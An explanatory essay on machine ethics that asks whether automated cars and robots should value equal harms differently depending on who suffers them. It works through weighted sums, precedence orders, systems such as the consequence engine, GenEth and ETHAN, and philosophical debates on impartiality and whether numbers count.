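# When the same harm should count differently depending on who suffers it

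## What it means to value a harm by who suffers it

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral considerations into the decisions machines make, and much of it concerns automated cars. In ordinary traffic, such a car can usually plan its movements so that it harms no one. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) places the difficulty in abnormal conditions, where an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre sets the passenger's safety against that of somebody outside the car. The software then has to compare one person's danger with another's, and its designers have to settle, deliberately or by default, whether it matters who faces the danger.

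A design is recipient-blind if it values equal harms equally, whoever suffers them. It is recipient-dependent if it values equal harms differently depending on who suffers them, for instance by counting a passenger's broken leg as worse than a cyclist's identical one. Neither label implies that the design is good or bad.

### The parts of a score

An ethical feature is an ethically relevant aspect of an option that a machine scores, such as harm to a person or loss of privacy. Dennis and Fisher (2018) chose the term in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* after surveying systems whose designers spoke of features, principles or constraints. A simple example is GenEth, a program for analysing ethical dilemmas that Anderson and Anderson published in 2014. It compares two options at a time, scoring each on every relevant feature, and bases its preference on the differences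 between the scores. Dennis and Fisher leave open what makes a feature suitable and whether "safety" should be one feature or several.

The recipient is the person or group on whom a harm or risk falls. Severity is how bad the harm is for that person, regardless of how much the person should count. Crash researchers often measure it on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades a casualty by the worst single injury, from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). The grades are only a rough guide to how an injury affects someone's life. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British charity's review of the crash literature, notes that some leg injuries graded 2 ("moderate") are life-changing, and that even a grade 1 neck injury can have long-term effects.

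Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, so a 1% chance of a grave injury and a 10% chance of an injury a tenth as bad are equal risks. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which "risk" can mean the unwanted event, its cause, or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this definition in risk analysis to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and calls it the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, though several philosophers find such definitions too limited.

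A weight, finally, is a number that multiplies a recipient's risk before the machine compares risks or adds them up. With one weight for each person, the score of an option is:

total = sum over all recipients of (weight × probability × severity)

The machine picks the option with the lowest total. If every weight is 1, the design is recipient-blind.

### A cyclist swerves into the lane

Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of an automated car with one passenger. The car can brake in its lane (option A) or steer into a barrier (option B). Either way, the cyclist, the passenger or both may suffer a serious injury, which we assume is the same for each. The example uses chances because the outcome of a manoeuvre is seldom certain. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, notes that driving at a reasonable speed carries some risk even with perfect sensing and hardware that never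 fails, since no computer can predict exactly what nearby vehicles will do.

The figures below are invented. One point stands for a 1% chance of the injury.

| Option | Passenger's chance | Cyclist's chance | Total, equal weights | Total, passenger weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 1% | 10% | 11 | 11.5 |
| B: steer into barrier | 8% | 1% | 9 | 13 |

With equal weights, the car chooses option B because it scores 9 points, lower than option A's 11. With a passenger weight of 1.5, the car brakes instead, and the cyclist's chance of injury is ten times what it would have been. If the passenger's weight is *w* and the cyclist's stays at 1, option A scores *w* + 10 and option B scores 8*w* + 1. A is lower when *w* + 10 < 8*w* + 1, or *w* > 9/7, about 1.29. Steering into the barrier takes 9 points of danger off the cyclist and puts 7 on the passenger, so the car stops doing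 it once each of the passenger's points counts for more than 9/7 of one of the cyclist's.

Only the ratio between the weights matters here. Keeping the passenger's weight at 1 and cutting the cyclist's below 7/9 (about 0.78) would also make the car brake, so giving the passenger extra weight and discounting the cyclist amount to the same policy in this example. A small preference for the passenger may not change the outcome. With the passenger's weight at 1.2 and the cyclist's at 1, the totals are 11.2 for braking and 10.6 for steering into the barrier, so the car still steers into the barrier. The threshold of 9/7 would change if the chances of harm were different.

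### A worse injury or a heavier weight

People often mistake a car's correct count of pedestrians' injuries for favouritism towards them. The same impact affects a pedestrian and a car's occupants very differently. According to the Road Safety Foundation, the best predictor of how badly a crash injures someone is the change in that person's velocity. A car that hits a pedestrian hardly slows, so its occupants' velocity hardly changes, while the pedestrian's changes by roughly the full speed of the car. By contrast, when a car drives at 40 mph into the side of an identical stationary car, one slows by about 20 mph and the other gains about 20 mph, so the occupants of both cars undergo a similar change. The European Commission adds that pedestrians and cyclists have no metal frame, seatbelt or airbag to absorb any of the energy.

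All of this is a difference in severity, so a recipient-blind car will go to some trouble to avoid pedestrians, whom it would harm more. Road-safety practice already works this way. The Road Safety Foundation's expert panel counted everyone's injuries equally and set a single tolerance, that no more than 10% of collisions should kill or seriously injure someone. This tolerance leads to different speeds: 30 mph where cars can meet only other cars head-on or side-on, 20 mph where pedestrians or cyclists mix with cars, and 10 mph where they are especially numerous or easily hurt, as around schools.

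Recipient-dependence begins only when equal injuries get different values, and an observer cannot always detect it from a car's behavior. If both weights in the cyclist example are 1, but the barrier or a hard stop would injure the passenger one and a half times as badly as the cyclist, the totals are 11.5 for braking and 13 for steering. These match the last column of the table, and the car brakes. It does so because its passenger would suffer more, whereas the car in the last column brakes because its passenger counts for more. Telling the two apart requires looking at how the software calculated the totals.

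### Impartial and partial demands

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether a person may, or must, care more about some people than others, and this debate underlies the choice of weights.

Bernard Gert defines impartiality relative to a group and a respect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts his definition as its starting point. Someone is impartial towards a group, in a certain respect, if her actions don't depend on which members gain or lose by them. A professor can be impartial among the candidates on a hiring committee, and impartial among her own children at home, while preferring her children to everybody else's. A car with a passenger weight of 1.5 may likewise be impartial among its passengers, rich or poor, and among the people outside, but partial between the two groups. Brad Hooker's distinction between the content of a rule and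 its application fits this case, because someone can impartially apply a rule that requires partiality.

A more demanding idea is that everybody's interests matter equally. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held it self-evident that no individual's good is more important than any other's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Thomas Nagel accepts this but asks whether that point of view should govern what people do, given that each person has their own life to lead.

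Treating people unequally is weak evidence of giving unequal weight to the harms they suffer. In a case William Godwin published in 1793, a fire threatens Archbishop Fénelon and a chambermaid, and a rescuer can save only one of them. Godwin would save the archbishop, whose writings will benefit thousands, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother. "What magic is there," he asked, "in the pronoun 'my'", to overturn such a verdict? Yet Godwin gives no extra weight to the archbishop's death for the archbishop's own sake. He favors the archbishop because he also counts what the readers would lose.

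Equal weights also leave some questions about impartiality open. Comparing 9 points with 11 assumes that dangers to different people can be added together, but John Taurek denied in 1977 that the goods of different people add up in this way. On his view, a lifeguard who can reach only one drowning swimmer in one place or five in another should toss a coin, which gives each of the six the same chance of rescue. Most consequentialists, who judge an act solely by its consequences, think it obvious that she should save the five.

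But people ordinarily believe that they owe more to some people than to others. Philosophers distinguish natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone, from special obligations, which someone owes to particular people because of a role, promise or relationship. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, anyone who knows that there is poison in the next person's glass must warn her simply because she is a person. But a man who has promised to remind a friend that she gave up alcohol for Lent owes her the reminder because he promised. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) observe in *Duties of special relationship* that some special obligations, such as commitments to parents, arise without any choice. Special obligations bind only the person who has them, and can do so even when that person would do more good by shirking them. *The Possibility of Special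 Duties* (1986) describes the treatment they require as "partisan".

Consequentialists can accept much of the behaviour and still reject the principle. Sidgwick argued that people do most good by looking after those close to them, whom natural affection moves them to help. On that account, the obligation to favour them derives from the good it does, so it lapses whenever a stranger would gain slightly more and nothing else is at stake. Someone could likewise defend giving extra weight to a passenger's injuries as a means to fewer injuries overall, or could hold that the passenger is owed that weight regardless. Samuel Scheffler describes two objections to the second view. The person under the obligation may ask why a relationship she never chose should impose extra burdens on her. Outsiders, such as the cyclist, may ask why others should get more merely because they are in the relationship.

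Special obligations rest on what philosophers call agent-relative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the term with the example of a woman who has a reason to phone her friend because the call would make the friend happy. If the whole reason is that the call would make *someone* happy, she would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would be equally happy to hear from her. That reason is agent-neutral, because it holds for anyone in a position to act on it. If the reason is that the call would make *her friend* happy, it is agent-relative, because it refers back to her, and other people may not share it. Derek Parfit similarly called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims.

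The weight given to a harm can depend on who suffers it without being agent-relative. Suppose two automated cars are about to collide. If each gives extra weight to its own passenger, the weighting is agent-relative, and the cars work against each other because they favour different people. If both give extra weight to whoever has the least protection, the weighting still depends on who is harmed, but it is not agent-relative because both cars favour the same person.

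Ordinary morality contains demands of both sorts, and the law of the sea combines them in a single sentence. *(No) Help in Sight*, a study of unmanned ships and the duty of rescue, sets out Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which obliges states to require a ship's captain to assist "any person found at sea in danger of being lost", regardless of nationality, fare or any earlier connection with the ship. The captain must do this only so far as it brings no serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers. This limit involves no comparison of numbers or chances, so serious danger to the people aboard releases the captain even if the people in the water will certainly drown. The wish to avoid a second emergency doesn't fully explain this, and it is hard to make sense of unless those aboard have a claim on the captain that the others lack.

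### Grounds for a difference

Those who want to weight people in traffic unequally appeal to several facts about them. One is role, since a company that agrees to carry a passenger may owe that passenger a care it does not owe strangers. Another is benefit, on the view that whoever gains from a journey should bear more of its danger. Consent may also matter, because a person who accepted a risk seems to have less to complain about than one who had no say, though Hansson (2013) leaves open whether consent justifies exposing someone to a risk. Vulnerability is the reason for giving pedestrians and cyclists extra weight, beyond counting their injuries as more severe. Responsibility would reduce the weight of the cyclist's risk, because the cyclist helped create the danger by swerving. Some would also consider personal characteristics such as age, so that an injury to a child would count for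 more than the same injury to an adult.

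## How a machine can take the recipient into account

A designer who accepts one of these grounds can build it into software in three main ways. The program can score harm to each kind of recipient as a separate ethical feature and apply a rule that compares the features. It can multiply each recipient's risk by a weight and add up the results. Or it can rank the recipients in a precedence order and consider a lower-ranked one only when the options are equally good for those above.

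### The cyclist under each design

In the cyclist example, braking gives the passenger 1 point of danger and the cyclist 10, while steering into the barrier gives the passenger 8 and the cyclist 1. A program with separate features for "injury to the passenger" and "injury to the cyclist" would record that braking is 7 points better for the passenger and 9 points worse for the cyclist. The program still needs a rule for choosing between the two actions. If the rule adds the differences, braking is 2 points worse overall and the car steers into the barrier, as a recipient-blind car would. Listing recipients separately therefore isn't enough to make a design recipient-dependent.

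A more elaborate rule could favour the passenger whenever this reduces the passenger's harm by at least 5 points and increases the cyclist's by no more than 20, and otherwise pick the option with the lower total. With this rule, the car brakes. If braking gave the cyclist a 30% chance of injury instead of 10%, the cyclist's harm would increase by 29 points and the car would steer. A designer can build in such a limit, but somebody has to work out the rule, and each new kind of recipient adds another feature for it to cover.

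A weight replaces the rule with a fixed ratio. At a passenger weight of 1.5, one percentage point of danger to the passenger always counts as much as 1.5 points of danger to the cyclist. The car brakes in the original example, but it would steer if braking gave the cyclist more than an 11.5% chance of injury. The cyclist's danger always counts toward the total, though a very large passenger weight could keep it from ever changing the choice.

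Under a precedence order with the passenger first, the car compares 1 with 8 and brakes, without considering the cyclist's chance of injury. If braking instead gave the passenger a 1% chance of serious injury and the cyclist a 90% chance, while steering gave the passenger a 2% chance and the cyclist none, the car would still brake to spare the passenger one percentage point of risk. A weighted design would do this only if it counted the passenger's risk more than 90 times as heavily as the cyclist's.

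| Design | Original figures | Changed figures |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features, differences added | Steer | Steer |
| Separate features, rule with a limit of 20 | Brake | Steer |
| Passenger weight of 1.5 | Brake | Steer |
| Precedence order, passenger first | Brake | Brake |
| Precedence order, cyclist first | Steer | Steer |

Putting the cyclist first creates the same problem for the passenger, since the car would then impose a 90% chance of injury on them to lower the cyclist's risk by one percentage point.

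The lower-ranked person affects the decision only when the options are tied for the higher-ranked person, and exact ties are rare when the program calculates chances finely. A designer can create ties by using a coarser scale. If the car treats every chance below 10% as the same, the passenger's 1% and 8% are equal, so even a passenger-first car considers the cyclist next and steers into the barrier. The coarseness of the scale can therefore matter as much as the ranking. A coarse scale also makes it easier for a weight to produce the same choices as a ranking. If chances come only in whole points from 0 to 100, a passenger weight above 100 gives the same choices as a passenger-first order in every two-person case, because a one-point difference for the passenger outweighs any possible difference for the cyclist.

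### The consequence engine

An early robot controller uses a precedence order. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt a system that Winfield, Blum and Liu had described the year before. Its central component, a consequence engine, simulates the robot's possible actions before the robot acts. In the basic scenario, a person is walking towards a hole. The robot normally avoids colliding with people, but here a collision would keep the person from falling in.

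The engine works in four steps:

1. It simulates every action open to the robot and records the outcome for each type of actor, for example that a human falls into the hole.
2. It turns each outcome into a severity score. The original proposal suggested 0 for an actor who is safe, 4 for one in a collision and 10 for one who falls into the hole.
3. It takes the type of actor that ranks first, adds up that type's scores under each action, and keeps only the actions with the lowest sum.
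4. It filters the remaining actions in the same way for the next type, and so on down the order.

The robot then chooses among whatever is left by an ordinary criterion, which in the 2015 version was distance to its goal. Suppose it has three actions, with humans ranked above robots:

| Action | Human's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on towards the goal | 10 | 0 |
| Block the human's path | 4 | 4 |
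| Block the path, then fall into the hole | 4 | 14 |

The filter for humans removes the first action. The filter for robots removes the third, in which the robot scores 4 for the collision plus 10 for the fall. So the robot blocks the human's path. If robots had been ranked first, it would have carried on and let the human fall.

The order ranks types of actor, so the engine treats a harm the same way whichever human suffers it, but differently if a robot suffers it. Dennis and colleagues point out that a type may contain just one individual, so the same program could rank one person above another.

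Because the engine adds scores within a type, three humans in collisions score 12 in total, while one human in the hole scores 10. The engine would therefore let one person fall rather than have three people bumped. This result comes from the severity scores, so no change in the ranking would alter it.

### What the trials and the proofs established

Winfield, Blum and Liu had tested the original controller on e-pucks, small and fairly simple robots. One e-puck, the rescuer, had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while others played humans moving towards the hole. The rescuer could turn a "human" away by driving at it, which triggered its built-in avoidance behaviour. The rescuer never fell in, and when there was one human, it always saved it. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs, both in 9%, and neither in roughly 42%.

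These figures are weak evidence of whether the robot had the right priorities, because the results also depended on noise in the system, on which human moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach them both. The e-pucks' program scored each possible action and took the one with the highest score, rather than filtering actions in the way described above. The score was a weighted sum of the robot's closeness to its goal and to the humans, and the danger to the robot and to the humans. According to Dennis and colleagues, suitable weights can make such a sum rule out actions just as a precedence order does, and the original team had chosen weights of that kind.

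The 2015 contribution was to test the reasoning with model checking, a method that explores every possible run of a program to see whether a stated property always holds. The method needs a finite number of situations, so the team replaced the physical arena with a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each of the two humans had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at each turn.

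The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its target. It could not confirm that the humans never fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. The team did prove, for each human, that if the robot believed the person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, the person did not fall. In a further calculation, the first human never fell, while the second fell with a probability of about 72%. This difference was an accident of the set-up, in which the robot always began by moving to the same far corner, leaving the hole between it and the second human.

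The team then tested the engine without any surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions and used the model checker to attach every possible combination of four outcomes to each: a human in the hole, a robot in the hole, a human in a collision and a robot in a collision. The engine selected an action that put a human in the hole only when every alternative did too. It selected one that put the robot in the hole only when every alternative either did the same or put a human in the hole or in a collision.

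The robot goes into the hole to spare a human a bump, so the lower-ranked party is neglected, as in the changed cyclist example. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express the view that a robot may come "too close" to a person if that prevents its own destruction. The language also treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, and it looks only one action ahead, so the robot may walk into a position where every remaining choice is bad.

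The neglect may be tolerable when the lower-ranked party is a machine as unimportant as an e-puck, but it is much harder to accept when that party is a cyclist, and the proof would be just as valid. Model checking showed that the program followed the order its designers intended, but could not show that the order was right or that a simulator would predict the physical world correctly. Nine years later, in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) still considered the question of which properties a machine-ethics system should have to be open, and argued that collecting values from stakeholders does not guarantee that such a system is correct.

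### Learning the rule from ethicists

In the consequence engine, programmers wrote the ranking themselves. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, wanted the principles that guide machines to come from a consensus of ethicists. Their program holds a dialogue with ethicists about particular cases and uses inductive logic programming, which infers general rules from examples, to find a principle that fits their judgements. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) explains that they chose this approach because the ethical issues that intelligent systems raise are likely to go beyond what the systems' original designers can grasp. GenEth had two forerunners, MedEthEx, which gave advice on biomedical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminded elderly patients to take their medication. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes both as learning the same sort of preference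 between actions as GenEth.

GenEth turns each ethical feature into a duty to minimise or maximise it. The principle it learns uses inequalities to divide the possible combinations of differences between two actions' scores into regions, each with a preferred action. In one region, for example, a small advantage in patient safety might outweigh a large loss of privacy, while a different combination of the two might fall in a region where the other action is preferred. The program can justify a choice by stating how the two actions compared and which part of the principle applied.

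The Andersons later connected GenEth to a simulator for Nao robots, which are small humanoids. The robot had six possible actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication or notifying an overseer of a problem. Its principle drew on eight features, including harm, respect for autonomy and the robot's readiness, but these did not distinguish one person's harm from another's. In the cyclist example, ethicists could instead use separate features for injury to the passenger and injury to the cyclist. The limits of 5 and 20 points in the rule above would then come from their judgements about cases, rather than being invented by a programmer.

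That works only if the ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson expect agreement in many areas because they think people find it easier to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. This is plausible for a machine that reminds a patient to take a pill. Deciding how a car should divide danger between two people is much closer to deciding how people should treat one another, so there is less reason to expect agreement there.

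In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons recommend keeping humans involved in decisions where the ethics is in dispute. Ben Byford objects in the same paper that people can't react fast enough in many domains, and gives autonomous vehicles as the obvious example. People would have to make any decision about the passenger and the cyclist before the journey, so it would still have to be written into the car's rule.

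### Whose safety

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft in exceptional circumstances, when they may have to break the ordinary rules. Its list of ethical features distinguishes between recipients of harm. A planning system proposes several plans and labels each with the features it would violate, such as a type of collision or a breach of the Rules of the Air. ETHAN then ranks the plans by a policy that depends on the context. Model checking established that if ETHAN picked a plan with a violation, all the other plans were worse under that policy.

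The features include "do not collide with people" and "do not collide with aircraft". Both concern safety, but because they are separate, the policy can treat one kind of collision as worse than the other. However, the labels are based on what the aircraft would hit, which is a poor guide to who would be hurt, since "aircraft" covers both airliners with people aboard and small drones with no one aboard.

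In 2018, Dennis and Fisher asked whether safety should be one feature or several, using ETHAN's pair as one of their examples. They raised the possibility of a hierarchy, with "safety" at the top and separate features below it that specify whose safety. They also asked how much a feature should record about an effect's severity and uncertainty. They considered both questions partly practical and partly philosophical.

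Dennis and Fisher propose an architecture in which several evidential reasoners each deal with one ethical feature. One might estimate danger by simulation, while another works out who would learn a piece of private information, which simulating movements cannot show. Each puts its findings about the available options into logical or numerical form and passes them to an ethical arbiter, which compares the options and reports back to the machine. Engineers can therefore check the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher suggest that the evidence could include how certain and how severe an effect is, who would suffer it and how many people it would affect, but they leave this choice open.

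Suppose the safety reasoner reports only totals, 11 for braking and 9 for steering. The arbiter can't give the passenger extra weight, because the totals don't show which points are the passenger's. If the reasoner had already applied a weight, the totals would be 11.5 and 13, and an engineer who inspected only the arbiter wouldn't see that weight. If the evidence instead lists the passenger's chance of harm and the cyclist's separately, the arbiter can use any of the three designs, including equal weights, and any difference in treatment is visible.

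Even a recipient-blind machine must distinguish a collision that would injure one person from one that would injure four, because it counts each injury. It needs information about who those people are only where that affects how severe their injuries would be.

A machine can have a separate feature for each combination of harm and recipient, or it can attach a note to each piece of evidence that identifies who would be harmed. Both methods can carry the same information, but the first needs more features. Five kinds of harm and four kinds of recipient make 20 features, and a principle like GenEth's would need judgements about how they combine. With notes, there are still only five features, and the designer can set one weight for each kind of recipient. Notes are less flexible, though, because the designer would need extra rules to express, for instance, that passengers take priority for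 injury but not for privacy.

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, take something close to the second route. They list more than 66 types of harm and, separately, seven classes of entity that can suffer them, from individual humans to institutions, ecosystems and social norms. They also describe which victims different ethical theories emphasise. On their account, utilitarianism gives great weight to harms that add up across large groups, while the ethics of care, which centres on relationships of dependence, treats harm to dependent people as especially grave.

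Harms and victims are not completely separated, because the list of harms includes "harm to animals" and "harm to plants", which each name a victim. The classes are also too broad to distinguish between people in a collision, since a passenger and a cyclist are both living individuals. The scheme classifies harms but gives no procedure for choosing between actions.

### Planning with several moral considerations

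More recent planners can keep several moral considerations separate while looking many steps ahead, which the consequence engine could not do. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action can lead to several new situations, each with a known probability. The extended model includes a set of moral theories, each with its own way of judging outcomes. Stakeholders choose the theories and rank them, with ties allowed.

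The test case is an old dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some that he could steal. In the experiment, a new supply is due in 200 minutes, and the planner works in ten-minute steps. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step and Carla has a 10% chance. The planner represents the two recipients as two moral theories, one that counts only Hal's well-being and one that counts only Carla's.

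The planner has Hal steal the insulin when the theories rank equally or when Hal ranks first. When Carla ranks first, he has to wait at home because any risk to her rules out stealing, even though twenty steps at a 60% chance of death each leave him almost no hope of surviving. This is the usual defect of a precedence order, and it appears here in a planner ten years newer than the consequence engine. On the paper's scale of expected harm, stealing adds about 1.1 points for Carla and removes about 1.3 for Hal. If the planner had added the two harms together, giving Carla's just under 1.2 times the weight of Hal's would have been enough to favor waiting. A modest preference for her could therefore have led to the same choice, but that choice would have depended on the size of the risks.

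At equal rank, the planner uses a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, rather than adding up the two people's losses. The procedure judges a decision by how it would look after each possible outcome. A plan incurs regret in an outcome if, by some theory, another plan ended better and also had better prospects in advance. The planner multiplies each regret by the probability of its outcome and picks the plan with the lowest score.

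When the two people rank equally, stealing scores 0.109, which Kolker and colleagues take as a sign of a real dilemma. When either person is ranked first, the score falls to zero, because the planner discards an objection based on a lower-ranked theory whenever the chosen plan is better under a higher-ranked one. Hal's near-certain death then doesn't affect the score, so anyone who used the score to look for hard cases would miss this one.

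The planner can represent recipients only if a designer writes a theory for each. It has no general way to state who suffers a harm. A busy junction might need a dozen such theories, and Kolker and colleagues recommend their algorithm only for small problems because they expect its running time and memory use to grow exponentially. The insulin case had just 286 combinations of situation and time.

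Other designers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object that a single moral reward leaves room for only one kind of moral reason, that is, one respect in which an action can be good. For the car, a single reward would merge the passenger's injury and the cyclist's into one number. A designer could still weight the injuries before merging them, but the program would receive only the combined number.

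One alternative, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, uses several reward functions, each representing a value. The program maximises the reward for the highest-ranked value before turning to the next. These functions do not distinguish between recipients, although a designer could in principle give the passenger and the cyclist separate ones.

That would produce another precedence order, and Knoks and Slavkovik criticise fixed orders for giving moral factors the same relative importance in every situation. They note that saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but philosophers generally accept that a promise may matter more than someone's welfare in other circumstances. A passenger-first order has the same fault when it treats a one-point danger to the passenger as more important than a 90-point danger to the cyclist.

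## The view that everyone's harm counts the same

A designer can avoid both rankings and the search for the right ratio by setting every weight to 1.

### Why a machine has less excuse for favourites

A broken leg is as bad for a cyclist as for a passenger. Most people still think a parent may pull her own child out of danger before a stranger's, because she loves that child and has her own life to lead. An automated car has no child to love and no life to lead, so that reason doesn't apply to it. If it favours somebody, it does so on behalf of an owner, a passenger or a manufacturer, and they have to justify the preference.

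Human drivers can also plead lack of time. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, points out that drivers decide under great stress and with little forethought, whereas a programmer may have written the car's decision months or years earlier. People may forgive a driver who swerves to save herself, but a company that plans the same manoeuvre has a weaker excuse. Copying human drivers would not help, because a person might push a nearby vehicle into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision, and Goodall warns that software trained on human behaviour could learn to do the same. He thinks ethics would probably require the car to value all humans equally.

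British workshops and surveys described by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund found broad support for protecting all road users equally. But Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that no survey of what people value can show by itself what a machine ought to do. If a culture valued the members of a minority less, a car built on its preferences would protect them less. So however popular equal weights are, they still need the argument from impartiality. That argument creates only a presumption, which a good enough reason for favouring someone could overturn.

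### Sometimes a passenger, sometimes a pedestrian

Most people who ride in cars also walk, and many cycle, so they have a selfish reason to want a rule that protects them in each role. In the cyclist example, steering into the barrier lowers the danger to the cyclist by 9 points and raises the danger to the passenger by 7. Someone equally likely to be either person is 1 point safer on average if the car steers.

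This reasoning weakens as people's habits diverge. Anyone who would be the passenger in more than 9 out of 16 such emergencies, about 56%, does better if the car brakes. People who are never passengers gain from equal weights in this example, but they lose when the positions are reversed. Suppose a manoeuvre would reduce the passenger's harm by 9 points and increase the cyclist's by 7. A car that weighted their harm equally would carry it out, so someone who only ever cycles would bear the 7 points every time and never gain the 9. She would do better under a rule that put people outside the car first.

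Many people will be in her position while automated cars are expensive or available only in some places. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, considers this period, when a rule for crashes can systematically shift risk between those who ride in such cars and those who don't. MIT Media Lab's *Future forward proposal for a system of streets and autonomous vehicles* describes a possible later period, in which the cars operate as shared transit, like buses. Anyone would then be as likely to be riding as walking, so the argument from self-interest would regain much of its force. It would still be weak for people who cannot use the service or live where there isn't one.

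Another version of the argument doesn't depend on anybody's habits. John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Behind the veil, the woman who only cycles doesn't know this about herself, so she can't insist on a rule that favours cyclists. This version withstands the objection, but it appeals to her sense of fairness, with no guarantee that she will benefit from the rule in return.

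### A rule that outsiders can check

Manufacturers have a reason to favour their customers, since few people want a car that might protect a stranger at their family's expense. Goodall worries that a manufacturer could hide such a preference in a neural network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it. He recommends starting with open rules that minimise overall damage, agreed by developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists. His rules do not count everyone's harm quite the same, because they include protecting vulnerable users "foremost".

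A simple test of whether a car weights everyone's harm equally is to swap two people's figures in a simulation and see whether the car's choice changes. In the cyclist example, the swap means that braking gives the passenger 10 points and the cyclist 1, while steering gives the passenger 1 and the cyclist 8. A recipient-blind car steers both before and after the swap. A car with a passenger weight of 1.5 brakes before it and steers after it, which reveals the preference. A car with a weight of 1.2 would pass this test, so the inspector needs many cases, including some with close totals.

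The test covers the weights but not the estimates of severity, so a manufacturer could pass it while rating a passenger's whiplash as highly as a cyclist's fractured skull. The choice of unit also matters. Goodall notes that a car that measured harm in insurance costs would hit the cheaper of two vehicles, and even one that counted injuries might steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. However, an equal rule has no weights for age or sex, so it would comply with any law against them.

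### Four pedestrians and a wall

Counting everyone's harm equally can mean at least three things. A car might minimise the total harm, give each person an equal chance of avoiding harm, or protect whoever would be worst off. These approaches differ most clearly when the car must choose between harming several people and harming one.

Engineers often reply that such cases will hardly ever happen. The philosopher Derek Leben calculates in *Ethics for Robots* (2019) that cars ten times safer than human drivers would still have roughly 3,000 fatal crashes a year in the United States. He also expects the choices made in extreme cases to guide smaller ones, such as the angle at which a car slows down. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) also argues that simplified cases are relevant to real cars.

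*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) gives an example with invented figures. Four pedestrians stumble out from behind a parked car into the path of an automated car carrying one passenger. If the automated car slows down in its lane, it hits all four pedestrians, and each has a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, its passenger has a 1% chance. Anyone who escapes the collision has a 99% chance.

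Slowing down leads to 3.81 expected deaths (4 × 0.95 + 0.01), and swerving leads to 1.03 (0.99 + 4 × 0.01). The last column gives the chance of death for someone equally likely to be any of the five people.

| Meaning of "equal" | What the car does | Expected deaths | Chance of death, place unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | Swerves | 1.03 | 21% |
| Give each person an equal chance | Tosses a coin | 2.42 | 48% |
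| Protect whoever would be worst off | Slows down | 3.81 | 76% |

The car that protects the worst off slows down because a 5% chance of survival is better than the passenger's 1%. All three rules pass the inspector's test because none of them depends on who is the passenger and who is a pedestrian, but each leads to a different action.

### Whether the numbers should count

In "Should the Numbers Count?", Taurek would have the lifeguard toss a coin. According to Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Taurek thinks that only equal chances treat each person with the appropriate respect. In the car example, each person, whether passenger or pedestrian, stands to lose one life, and nobody suffers four deaths. A fair coin gives the passenger a 50% chance of survival and each pedestrian a 52% chance.

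Frances Kamm objects that the coin treats four against one the same as one against one. She argues that if an extra person makes no difference to the procedure, the procedure seems to deny that each person has equal significance. Walden illustrates her objection in *Aid That Leaves Something to Chance* with people stranded on two islands, where a coin toss would give equal respect to the islands instead of to the people on them. A follower of Taurek could answer that each additional pedestrian gets the same chance as the others, and that this is all the respect anyone can claim.

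That answer is more plausible for a lone rescuer than for software that will decide many crashes. Over ten crashes like this one, cars that toss coins would kill about 14 more people than cars that swerve. Taurek would refuse to add those deaths together, but we can object to the coin without adding them. A person who might be in any of the five places has a 48% chance of dying if the car tosses a coin and a 21% chance if it swerves.

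In *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2021), Tobey Scharding looks for a middle position between tossing a coin and counting lives. The paper compares four algorithms: kill fewer people, protect passengers, equal concern for survival, and recognise everyone's interests. Scharding argues that killing a smaller group to spare a larger one on the basis of numbers alone disrespects the humanity of those killed. The algorithm that recognises everyone's interests would probably still kill fewer people, but not on the basis of numbers alone.

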